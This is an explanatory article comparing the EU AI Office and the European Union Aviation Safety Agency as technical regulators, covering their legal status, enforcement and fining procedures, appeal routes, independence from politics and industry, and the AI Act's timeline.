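# The EU AI Office and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) compared as technical regulators

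## What the AI Office and EASA are

The European AI Office and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both regulate technology for the European Union. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that carries out the Commission's tasks under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Its main job is to supervise the companies that provide large, general-purpose AI models. EASA, based in Cologne, certifies aircraft designs and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Both must judge complicated products that few people outside the manufacturers understand well. But they hold quite different positions within the EU's institutions, so comparing them requires some background on how those institutions work.

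### The Commission, its departments and the EU agencies

The European Commission is the EU's executive. A college of 27 commissioners, one from each member state, heads it. *Regional aviation safety organisations*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden (Ratajczyk, 2014), explains that the Commission has a monopoly on proposing legislation, the European Parliament and the Council (where national ministers meet) act as co-legislators, and the Court of Justice exercises judicial control. The Commission also enforces some EU law itself, for instance against cartels. It proposed the AI Act in 2021 and now enforces part of it.

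The AI Office belongs to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), which handles digital policy from telecoms to online platforms. A directorate-general is a department of the European Commission, roughly what a ministry is to a national government. A senior official, the director-general, runs it and answers to a commissioner. It has its own staff and yearly management plan, but it is not a separate legal entity from the Commission.

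EASA is an EU agency, a body separate from the Commission. Parliament and Council create such agencies by regulation, a law that binds directly in every member state, and give each one a director, a management board and its own legal personality. EASA's management board represents the member states and the Commission, and its Executive Director, Florian Guillermet, also answers to Parliament and Council. According to EASA, the EU chose this form to partly separate the technical measures that safety requires from the politics of aviation law.

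### How EASA came about and what it does

Before EASA, each European state regulated aviation safety for itself. The national authorities tried to align their requirements through an association they had formed, the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA). The JAA could recommend common rules but not impose them, and it could not issue certificates on its members' behalf. States interpreted the same standards differently, which by EASA's account made regulation less efficient and compliance more expensive. By December 1992 the aviation industry was pressing for a single European airworthiness organisation.

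The first plan was to create an international organisation with its own treaty, but it failed. According to Ratajczyk, some governments argued that rules from a body outside the EU could apply directly in their countries only after a constitutional change and possibly a referendum. EU case law also limited the powers that the EU could give to an outside organisation. The EU could probably have let such a body decide individual cases but not adopt general rules with direct effect, so the new body would have had the same main weakness as the JAA. In 2000 the Commission proposed an EU agency instead, and Parliament and Council founded it with Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002 of 15 July 2002. The JAA continued until June 2009, and only its training arm remains.

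The agency's scope has grown since. Its present legal basis is Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, known as the Basic Regulation. EASA drafts safety legislation, gives technical advice to the Commission and the member states, and inspects how national authorities apply the rules. It issues type certificates, which approve the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. It also approves companies that design aircraft, anywhere in the world, and production and maintenance companies outside the EU. Foreign airlines need its authorisation to fly to the EU. EASA is not responsible for aviation security, such as airport screening and counter-terrorism.

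National authorities still certify individual aircraft, license pilots and carry out many other operational tasks. EASA approves a design once, and a national authority then certifies each aircraft built to it. A certificate from either level is valid in all member states without further evaluation. Ratajczyk says that EASA is not a single aviation authority for Europe, and prefers to speak of an "EU civil aviation safety system" in which member states have primary responsibility for implementing the law.

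### How the AI Office came about and what it does

The European Commission created the AI Office through its own short decision, *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024), dated 24 January 2024 and in force from 21 February. The Commission wanted preparations for the AI Act to start early. Parliament and Council had reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023 but had not yet adopted it, so the decision refers throughout to a "forthcoming Regulation".

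The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and did not make the Office any more separate from the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement the law and supervise AI. References to the AI Office in the Act mean the Commission.

Under the 2024 decision, the Office develops tools and benchmarks for evaluating what general-purpose models can do. It also watches for unforeseen risks from these models, investigates possible breaches and helps to prepare the Commission's decisions on them. For the Act as a whole, it drafts guidance and helps to prepare requests for technical standards. It also encourages codes of practice and runs the secretariat of the AI Board, the committee of member states. Its promotional task is a little odd compared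 with the others. It must support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and the competitiveness of the EU economy.

Its structure reflects that mixture. As of May 2026, the European Commission's *European AI Office* listed six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Two of the units, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", have names that suggest a regulator. The other four are "Excellence in AI and Robotics", "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination", "AI for Societal Good" and "AI in Health and Life Science". More than 125 people work across all six, so that figure overstates the number who supervise models.

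### Models, systems and systemic risk

The AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately, and the AI Office has different powers over each. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It has no general definition of a model, but in ordinary technical usage a model is the trained component that does the inferring, and the system is the product built around it, with an interface, filters and connections to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses GPT models to generate its answers. The closest equivalent to a model in aviation is probably the engine, which EASA certifies separately from the aircraft.

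The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. Developers often train such models by self-supervision, in which the model learns from large amounts of raw data without human labels. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to one of the Act's recitals (the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law), a company that puts its own model into its own product and sells the product has also placed the model on the market. The duties for models then apply on top of those for systems, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

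Those duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers in third countries as well as in the EU.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to models with high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale along the chain of products that use them. The market effect must come from the number of people the models reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive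 cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

A model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The threshold for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve.

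To make that test workable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform on decimal numbers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the relevant article unchanged, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* still has 10^25. The threshold is useful because a company can count the operations, but the count is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Developers learn to get more out of the same computation, so the Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when the state of the art makes that necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

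### Who enforces the AI Act

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, enforces the rules for them and imposes fines directly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* contrasts this with EU data protection law, where enforcement has been slow and fragmented across 27 national authorities, some of them short of resources.

Member states handle most of the supervision of AI systems. Each must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on its market, investigates breaches and handles complaints. Each also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. "High-risk" covers listed sensitive uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's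 own privacy regulator, oversees systems that EU institutions use.

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, and the 2026 amendments expanded this role. It is now "exclusively competent" for systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category has exceptions, including critical infrastructure, regulated products, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

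One provision of the amended Act gives the Office a role close to EASA's. When a high-risk system under the Office's supervision needs an outside assessment before sale, the Office is responsible for that assessment, but the Commission must have an approved body do the testing. Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems currently need such an assessment, and general-purpose models do not need one.

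The two regulators' responsibilities also meet in aircraft that use AI. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, and the 2026 amendments extended this requirement to more articles of Regulation 2018/1139. The Commission must do this without interfering with aviation's existing authorities and procedures, so EASA still certifies aircraft with AI in their controls.

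National enforcement has started slowly. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that one week before the 2 August 2025 deadline, 13 member states had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. By March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao (2026) cites in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The AI Board is meant to link the national authorities. It has one representative per member state, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes its tasks as limited to advice and coordination. An advisory forum brings in industry, academia and civil society.

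### When the rules apply

The AI Act takes effect in stages. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers began. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

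The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. For the listed uses, the rules were originally due to apply in August 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; rules on governance |
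| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |

EASA is an agency with more than two decades of practice, while the AI Office is part of a Commission department and has four months of enforcement experience. Some of the differences between them are due to age and will fade. Others follow from decisions that legislators could reverse. Parliament and Council could turn the AI Office into an agency, for example, as they created one for aviation in 2002. But a new legal form would not give a general-purpose model a single intended use to test against, or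 make it possible to tell how dangerous training with 10^25 operations has made it. The comparison therefore has to separate the differences that come from the institution from those that come from the technology.

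## Legal personality and the power to decide

EASA has legal personality and the AI Office does not. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. A body that has it can take binding decisions, employ people, own property, sign contracts and appear in court. A body without it can do much of the same work, but another legal person has to act for it and answer for the result. The Commission does this for the AI Office. (Strictly speaking, the legal person is the European Union, which the Commission represents. But a company that objects to a Commission decision sues the Commission.)

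EASA's advantage over the AI Office is that it can take most of its everyday decisions without anyone else's approval. The AI Office is in a stronger position on fines because it is part of the European Commission, which imposes them, while EASA has to ask the Commission to do so.

### What changes in practice

The part of the Basic Regulation that governs the agency, reproduced in EASA's *Section I* (2018), makes EASA a legal person in every member state, with the fullest legal capacity that national law allows. According to Ratajczyk, its predecessor, the Joint Aviation Authorities, acted as a legal person only through a foundation under Dutch law. EASA can make contracts with the Commission, and has done so to provide technical help to countries outside the EU. The AI Office could not contract with the Commission, because the Commission would be on both sides.

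| | EASA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes decisions | The Executive Director, or staff with delegated powers | The Commission |
| Who employs the staff | EASA | The Commission |
| Who holds the budget | EASA | The Commission |
| Who signs contracts | EASA | The Commission, for the EU |
| Whom a company sues | EASA | The Commission |
| Who pays for unlawful damage | EASA | The EU |

The same EU staff regulations apply at both bodies, so their staffing differs mainly in who can hire people and move them. At EASA the management board holds the hiring powers and delegates them to the Executive Director. Under the European Commission's 2024 decision, the AI Office's officials come from DG CONNECT's existing staff, "in the light of budgetary constraints". The Office's operating money comes from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

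### What EASA can decide alone

EASA's Executive Director approves the agency's measures, including type certificates, which no minister or commissioner has to sign. The Director can delegate this power of approval to staff under rules that the Commission sets.

The management board has one member from each member state and two from the Commission. It appoints the Executive Director and sets the procedures for individual decisions. It also adopts the budget and the work programme by a two-thirds majority, although decisions on money and staff need the Commission's vote as well. The board can advise the director on any matter, but under the Basic Regulation it does not vote on whether a particular aircraft design is safe.

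EASA cannot adopt binding legislation. It drafts rules and sends them to the Commission as formal opinions, and the Commission adopts them. Where the rules are technical, the Commission "may not change their content without prior coordination with the Agency". The Commission must therefore consult EASA, but EASA cannot block changes. The AI Office also helps to draft Commission legislation, but it is a department of the Commission and has no similar protection if the commissioners want to change its text.

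On its own authority, EASA issues the more detailed technical documents, which are certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Ratajczyk explains that legislators gave the agency this power so that technical standards could keep up with operational experience and scientific progress. The documents are formally non-binding, but Ratajczyk argues that in practice certification specifications have the value of law.

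The Commission can also intervene in some of EASA's individual decisions. EASA may exempt a certificate holder from a requirement, but if the exemption lasts more than eight months, the Commission checks whether it meets the legal conditions. If the Commission finds that it does not, EASA must revoke the exemption immediately. EASA also needs the Commission's agreement before it takes urgent measures against a design vulnerability that someone could exploit to attack an aircraft.

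### Why EASA depends on the Commission for fines

EASA cannot impose fines itself, but under Article 84 of the Basic Regulation it can ask the Commission to fine a certificate holder for an intentional or negligent breach. The fine may be up to 4% of the company's annual income or turnover. The Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments on a company that remains in breach, up to 2.5% of its average daily income or turnover. It may use either penalty only when the other measures in the regulation are inadequate or disproportionate.

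EASA carries out the investigation and can demand documents and oral explanations. It can also enter a company's premises, subject to national law. The detailed procedure dates from the agency's previous regulation. *Chapter II Non-Compliance Procedure* reproduces a version in which the certificate holder receives the allegations, the evidence and a warning that a fine may follow. EASA then establishes the facts. The later steps, according to the contents list in EASA's edition of the rules, are a statement of objections, an oral hearing, a report and the decision on the fine.

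The Commission can impose a fine only if EASA requests one, and it can refuse the request. Needing the Commission's agreement probably matters less to EASA than it would to a regulator that relied mainly on fines, because EASA can refuse or withdraw certificates itself, and an airline cannot normally fly an aircraft whose design has no valid certificate.

### Who decides for the AI Office

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust the work to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In effect, the Commission must give the work to a part of itself and can decide how to organise that part.

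The wording of the Act can obscure this. In the articles on models, the AI Office may open a dialogue with a provider or evaluate a model, while the Commission requests information, requires measures and imposes fines. But in the articles that the 2026 amendments added for AI systems, "the AI Office" opens investigations, makes companies' commitments binding and imposes fines. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the Office the same role over these systems as a national market surveillance authority.

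All of these decisions are legally the Commission's, because under Article 3(47) every reference to the AI Office is still a reference to the Commission. The Office has therefore not become a decision-maker in its own right, even for systems.

### From the case team to a fine

A case against a model provider might begin with the AI Office's own monitoring, a qualified alert from the scientific panel, or a complaint from a downstream provider (a company that builds its product on someone else's model). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) directs downstream providers' complaints to the Commission.

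The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with the provider as the Office's first tool of choice. If dialogue is not enough, the case team can use formal powers, beginning with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can consult the AI Board and evaluate the model itself.

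The procedure for a fine comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August. The Commission therefore had its enforcement powers for eight days before these detailed rules took effect. They set out the following steps:

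1. The Commission opens proceedings. It can investigate before doing so.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
3. The provider can ask to see the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, without other parties' business secrets. The full versions go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must not pass them on. Internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel stay closed.
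4. The provider can reply in writing. It has at least 21 days and 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes.
5. The Commission adopts a fine or closes the case by a decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, that company can comment before the Commission closes it.

The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its summary in *Article 101* (2026). It has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

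Unlike the procedure for EASA fines, these rules do not provide for an oral hearing, so an AI company has less opportunity than an aircraft manufacturer to argue its case in person. The short written procedure should make cases faster, but 50 pages is not much for a dispute about how a large model behaves.

The implementing regulation provides for "the Commission" to adopt the fine but does not specify who within it decides. Under the Commission's general working rules, the commissioners decide together as a college, and they can authorise one commissioner or a director-general to take more routine measures. The college adopts fines in competition cases and will probably adopt those under the AI Act too. The Legal Service and other interested departments normally comment on a draft before it reaches the commissioners. The case team would therefore write most of the decision, and the commissioners,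 who are politicians, would adopt it.

The commissioners, who are politicians, also make the final decision on a fine that EASA requests. But EASA is a separate body, so they cannot stop it from making the request. If the commissioners do not want to fine an AI company, they can drop the matter before any formal proposal exists.

### The Meroni doctrine

Being part of the Commission also frees the AI Office from a limit that the Court of Justice set in *Meroni* (1958) on the powers EU institutions can delegate to bodies that the treaties do not establish. As Ratajczyk explains, an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it can review strictly against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the other body's policy choices would then replace its own. Agencies can still have coercive powers. EASA can ground aircraft, and in 2014 the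 Court upheld an emergency power of the EU's securities regulator to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). But these powers have fairly specific conditions, whereas the AI Act lets the Commission have a model withdrawn where this is "necessary and appropriate", and deciding when a systemic risk justifies that takes a great deal of judgement. To give an AI agency the same power, legislators would probably have to define it much more narrowly or, as with EASA fines, leave the final decision to the Commission.

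### How companies can challenge decisions

A company that objects to an EASA decision must first go to the agency's Board of Appeal, within two months. The board's members have no other duties at EASA and may not take instructions from anyone. The Executive Director can correct the decision before the board examines it. If the company wins, the board sends the case back to EASA, which must take a new decision in the light of the ruling. If the company loses, it can go to the EU courts. Member states and EU institutions can go there directly. The AI Act does not create a board of appeal for model providers, so they must challenge the Commission directly in court. Companies in both fields also challenge fines directly in court, because the Commission imposes them. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

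### If the Commission reorganised DG CONNECT

The Commission could split DG CONNECT in two and move the AI Office's safety staff to another department. It has reorganised this area before. *AI Office* (Table.Media, May 2024) reported that the Commission was creating the Office by restructuring DG CONNECT's former Department A.

Moving the AI Office from DG CONNECT to elsewhere in the Commission would have little legal effect on AI companies. Open investigations, information requests and fines would continue, since they belong to the Commission and not to a particular unit. The Commission would have to amend its 2024 decision placing the Office there, but it could do this without asking Parliament or the Council.

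The practical effects could be larger. The staff might get a new director-general with different priorities, and some of the people who know a case might leave or move to other work. When Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026, they added a recital in which they asked the Commission to give the Office enough money, equipment and permanent staff with technical expertise. But a recital is not binding by itself, and this one does not affect the EU's budget procedure.

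The Commission could not reorganise EASA in this way or move its safety engineers to another department. The agency's management board decides its structure at directors' level, and the Executive Director decides the rest. The Commission's two representatives on the board can withhold their support on budget and staff matters, which gives it considerable influence over the agency's resources. The Commission also evaluates EASA every five years. If it concludes that the agency is no longer justified, it can propose to amend or repeal the Basic Regulation, but Parliament and Council would have to agree.

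### If a provider contested a withdrawal order

Under the AI Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider withdraw a model from the EU market. A provider that does not comply risks a fine, so in practice the request is an order. EU market surveillance law gives the provider a right to respond first, normally with at least ten working days to do so.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, even before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must have a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

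The provider would challenge the order in the General Court, the EU court that hears such cases first. The Commission would defend the order, presumably with technical help from AI Office staff. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. A full case can easily take more than a year. By then the provider would probably have replaced the model with a newer one, so the decision on suspension could matter more to it than the final judgment.

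An aircraft manufacturer that lost a type certificate could appeal to EASA's Board of Appeal. Like an AI provider's court challenge, the appeal does not automatically suspend the decision, although EASA's Executive Director can suspend it. But the manufacturer would get a review by a specialised board before going to court, which is valuable because EU judges are often reluctant to replace an authority's complex technical assessment with their own. For an AI provider, the court is the first body outside the Commission that can overturn the decision.

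AI technology does not rule out a specialised appeal body, although it might be difficult to find qualified members with no ties to the providers. It would be more unusual for such a body to review a Commission decision than an agency's. Parliament and the Council could still add some form of independent technical review to the Act without turning the Office into an agency.

### Speed and permanence

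The Commission created the AI Office quickly. One commissioner, Thierry Breton, signed the decision on the Commission's behalf, and the Office existed more than five months before the AI Act entered into force. EASA's founding regulation took about two years from proposal to adoption. On a similar timetable, an AI agency proposed in January 2024 would have received its legal basis in early 2026, after model providers' duties had begun. It would still have needed a director, a board and staff.

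The disadvantage is that the Commission can change the Office as easily as it created it. The 2024 decision mentions that the Commission may revise it once the AI Act is law. But this freedom covers only the Office's organisation. The enforcement powers and the Commission's duty to entrust the work to the Office come from the Act, so changing them takes legislation. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) records that the Commission announced its proposal for the latest amendments on 19 November 2025 and that they entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026.

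The Commission therefore cannot abolish AI supervision by internal decision. It could, however, let the Office lose staff and expertise while all its legal powers remained in place. That would be harder to notice than a repeal and harder for Parliament to prevent.

An internal office looks like a reasonable choice for 2024. The Commission needed people to prepare for duties that were about a year and a half away, and it could not yet know which skills or units the work would require. The argument for an internal office weakens as the Office gains experience. Once its case teams understand particular companies and models, a reorganisation would do more damage than in 2024, and legislators would have more reason to protect the Office's staff and structure in the Act itself.

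## Independence from politics and from industry

EASA's founding law describes it as an independent agency, while neither the AI Act nor the Commission's 2024 decision describes the AI Office that way. But a regulator can be independent in at least three senses: free from political instructions, from the companies it regulates, or from goals that compete with safety. EASA is far better protected from political instructions than the AI Office is. The two regulators are closer in the other two senses, because EASA depends partly on manufacturers' fees and must also consider the competitiveness of Europe's aviation industry.

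### Political instructions

The Basic Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, 2018, consolidated on EUR-Lex) bars EASA's Executive Director from seeking or taking instructions from any government or other body. But this independence is "without prejudice to the powers of the Commission and of the Management Board", which include appointing and removing the director.

The Commission proposes a list of candidates for EASA's executive director, and the agency's management board picks one by a two-thirds majority. The candidate then answers questions from a committee of the European Parliament, which cannot block the appointment. The term is five years, and the board can extend it once if the Commission proposes this. The board can remove the director only if the Commission proposes it and two-thirds of the board agree, so neither the Commission nor the member states can dismiss a director alone.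 But a director who wants a second term has some reason to keep both satisfied.

The national members of EASA's board are mostly senior officials from ministries and aviation authorities rather than neutral experts, because they must be responsible for civil aviation safety policy in their own countries. France and Germany, where Airbus assembles most of its airliners, have one vote each, the same as Malta. The Commission has only two votes, but it can veto decisions on the budget, staffing, disciplining the director and rules on conflicts of interest. Political pressure can reach EASA through these decisions, but it cannot easily affect a particular type certificate, because the board does not vote on certificates.

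The AI Office's staff have no such protection from political interference. Under the European Commission's 2024 decision, the Office follows the Commission's internal processes and DG CONNECT's annual management plan. Its staff answer to the director-general, who answers to the commissioner for tech sovereignty, currently Henna Virkkunen. Neither the decision nor the AI Act forbids a commissioner from asking the Office to delay or drop a case.

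Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, and Koomen, an independent analyst, complain in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026) that the EU obliges national authorities such as data protection regulators to be independent but has no equivalent rule for the Commission. This slightly overstates the problem, because the EU Treaty forbids commissioners to take instructions from governments, in almost the same words as the rule for EASA's director. However, the AI Office has no protection from the commissioners themselves. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, so an official who checks AI systems for a member state has a clearer guarantee of independence than one who evaluates the most capable models at the AI Office.

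In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) argued that DG CONNECT's management plan would directly influence the Office's priorities and resources. They also worried that outsiders could not trace what the Office contributes to a Commission decision. The Office gives its advice inside DG CONNECT, a Commission department, and EU rules on access to documents let institutions withhold papers whose release would harm a company's commercial interests. Someone who suspects that politicians overruled the technical staff may therefore be unable to check. EASA follows the same access rules, but its decisions are at least separate from the Commission's, and it must give reasons for them.

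In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) call the AI Office a "quasi-agency", based on a comparison of its legal status and its workload. The Office is legally part of DG CONNECT. They attribute this arrangement mainly to a wish for coordination and coherent policy. But the Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, supports coordination between member states and takes part in standardisation, and they infer from this that it has "a degree of operational discretion in practice".

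The inference is plausible, since no commissioner can follow every technical exchange with a provider. But it is based on a list of tasks, not on any case in which the Office acted independently, and those who draw it describe the autonomy as limited and dependent on context. "Quasi-agency" is probably a fair description of how the Office works day to day, but in a disagreement with the commissioner it would have the same standing as any other department.

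### The regulated companies

The AI Office depends less than EASA on the industry's money. Companies pay EASA fees when they apply for certificates and while they hold them. The agency must adapt its fee-funded staffing to its workload and fee income, so it may have to cut posts if applications fall. Model providers pay no fees under the AI Act, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel points out in its policy brief *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), so the Office has no income to lose by upsetting them.

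EASA's fees give an individual manufacturer little leverage, because a company that dislikes EASA's questions cannot take its design to another EU certifier. Fees are more worrying where assessors compete for customers, and Novelli and colleagues report this concern about the approved bodies that assess some high-risk AI systems. Fees can also protect a regulator from politicians, because the Commission cannot then weaken it simply by cutting its budget. Bruegel makes this argument for a future digital agency, as do Zenner and Koomen. Fees make EASA somewhat less dependent on politicians and somewhat more dependent on industry, while the AI Office depends entirely on the EU budget.

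Both regulators need information from companies. Manufacturers carry out most of the tests and analyses behind a type certificate. EASA can examine their records and those of anyone else likely to hold relevant information, such as a supplier. Even without this power, manufacturers would have a good reason to cooperate, because they get no certificate until EASA is satisfied.

An AI company can release a model without approval, so it gains little by volunteering information. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an official complained in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even in the mandatory summary of their training data. Some smaller ones had been more forthcoming. The Commission can now demand information and fine a provider that refuses, but it still has to know what to ask for. Requiring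 approval before release would change this, but turning the Office into an agency would not.

Companies also have regular access to both regulators. This is not improper, since regulators have to learn about the technology from others. EASA's board must consult an advisory body of interested parties before it adopts the work programme or the budget, and four members of that body attend board meetings as observers. The AI Office must set up forums in which providers help develop codes of practice.

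Lobbying of the Commission as a whole is on a much larger scale. Zenner and Koomen put the digital industry's lobbying in Brussels at €151 million in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021, and say that the five largest US platforms had more than one Commission meeting per day. These figures cover all digital policy, so they are weak evidence about lobbying of the AI Office. A more specific risk is that a regulator short of technical staff will rely on outside experts with undisclosed ties to the companies it oversees. Aviation law has a partial safeguard against this. EASA can give certification work to outside bodies, but the law forbids tying their inspectors' pay to the number or results of their investigations.

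### The AI Office's double mission

The AI Office must both enforce the AI Act and promote the use of AI. In its 2024 decision, the European Commission described its policy as having a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks. The Office must promote "innovation ecosystems" with companies and start-ups, and help other departments use AI in their policies. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Office also runs the Apply AI Alliance, a forum for encouraging the use of AI, and coordinates the AI Factories, which give European developers access to supercomputers. The units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance therefore share their management with the Office's four other units, which mostly deal with innovation and uses of AI.

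EASA, like the AI Office, has more than one mission. Besides safety, the Basic Regulation's objectives include improving the competitiveness of the EU's aviation industry, promoting innovation and keeping regulation cost-efficient. When the Commission negotiates with other countries over the mutual recognition of certificates, EASA helps it "in the interest of European industry". But the regulation ranks safety above these other aims, as its "principal objective". The 2024 decision describes the AI Office's promotional tasks as "additional" to enforcement, but has no rule for resolving conflicts between the two.

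Such a conflict would probably affect small decisions more than a commissioner's open choice between danger and growth. A manager with one vacancy might hire someone to run an innovation programme instead of someone to test models, or might postpone an awkward letter to a European company that another unit is trying to help. Nobody has documented such a case at the AI Office. Combining the two roles also has a benefit, because staff who work with developers may hear about new techniques early.

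The Commission could separate the two missions without creating an agency by moving the four other units elsewhere in DG CONNECT and leaving an office that only enforces the law. The missions would then no longer compete for vacant posts within the office, but the same commissioner would still be responsible for both.

### The argument for separation

The argument for taking decisions about AI models away from the Commission runs roughly as follows:

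1. Safety decisions should rest on technical evidence.
2. A political body also weighs trade and competitiveness.
3. The decisions should therefore move to an independent body.

Technical tests might show that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, but they cannot settle how much of that risk Europeans should accept in return for the model's benefits. EASA's certification staff rarely have to answer that kind of question from scratch, because they check designs against detailed requirements that already reflect an acceptable level of risk. The AI Act has no comparable requirements for models, so whoever decides that a systemic risk is too high also sets the standard for acceptable risk.

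Independence matters most when the regulator orders the withdrawal of a major model. Thousands of European companies might have built products on it, and the developer's home government would probably protest. Opponents of separating the AI Office from the Commission can reasonably argue that such an order is political and that the people responsible should be democratically accountable. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission but not the head of an agency like EASA.

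EASA's power to ground aircraft is a partial counterexample. A grounding can strand passengers and cost airlines a lot of money, yet few people think a commissioner should make the decision. But EASA makes it by applying an existing standard. If regulators and developers agreed on similar limits for AI models, the democratic objection would be much weaker.

Alternatively, an independent body could publish its finding on how dangerous a model is, and a commissioner could decide what to do and defend that choice in public. EU aviation law already divides responsibility for fines this way, with EASA investigating and the Commission deciding. Zenner and Koomen instead propose that the Commission decide which models pose systemic risk and that an agency handle investigations, fines and remedies. That would protect individual cases from interference, but presumably it would leave the decision to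 withdraw a model to officials whom Parliament cannot remove.

The Commission weighs trade and competitiveness, since it negotiates trade agreements and proposes industrial policy. But these wider responsibilities can help enforcement as well as hinder it. A commissioner dealing with a foreign government or a very large company can draw on all the Commission's powers, including those over trade, mergers and online platforms, whereas the head of a small agency would have only the AI Act.

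Political pressure could also make enforcement too harsh. Bruegel warns that the Commission might punish foreign companies excessively in the belief that this would make Europe less dependent on their technology. The AI Act's loosely defined systemic risks would leave room for that. There is some evidence from other sectors that pressure leads to leniency. Bruegel cites Lambert (2019), which found that US regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Trade threats from governments are a different kind of pressure, and the evidence on them is more recent and much less systematic.

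### Political influence in 2025 and 2026

Concerns about competitiveness clearly influenced the content of the AI Act. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission proposed the latest amendments, openly citing competitiveness and lighter regulatory burdens. Parliament and the Council then postponed the high-risk rules. This documented influence was on legislation, where elected politicians are entitled to weigh such concerns. An independent agency would not have prevented it, just as EASA cannot prevent changes to aviation law.

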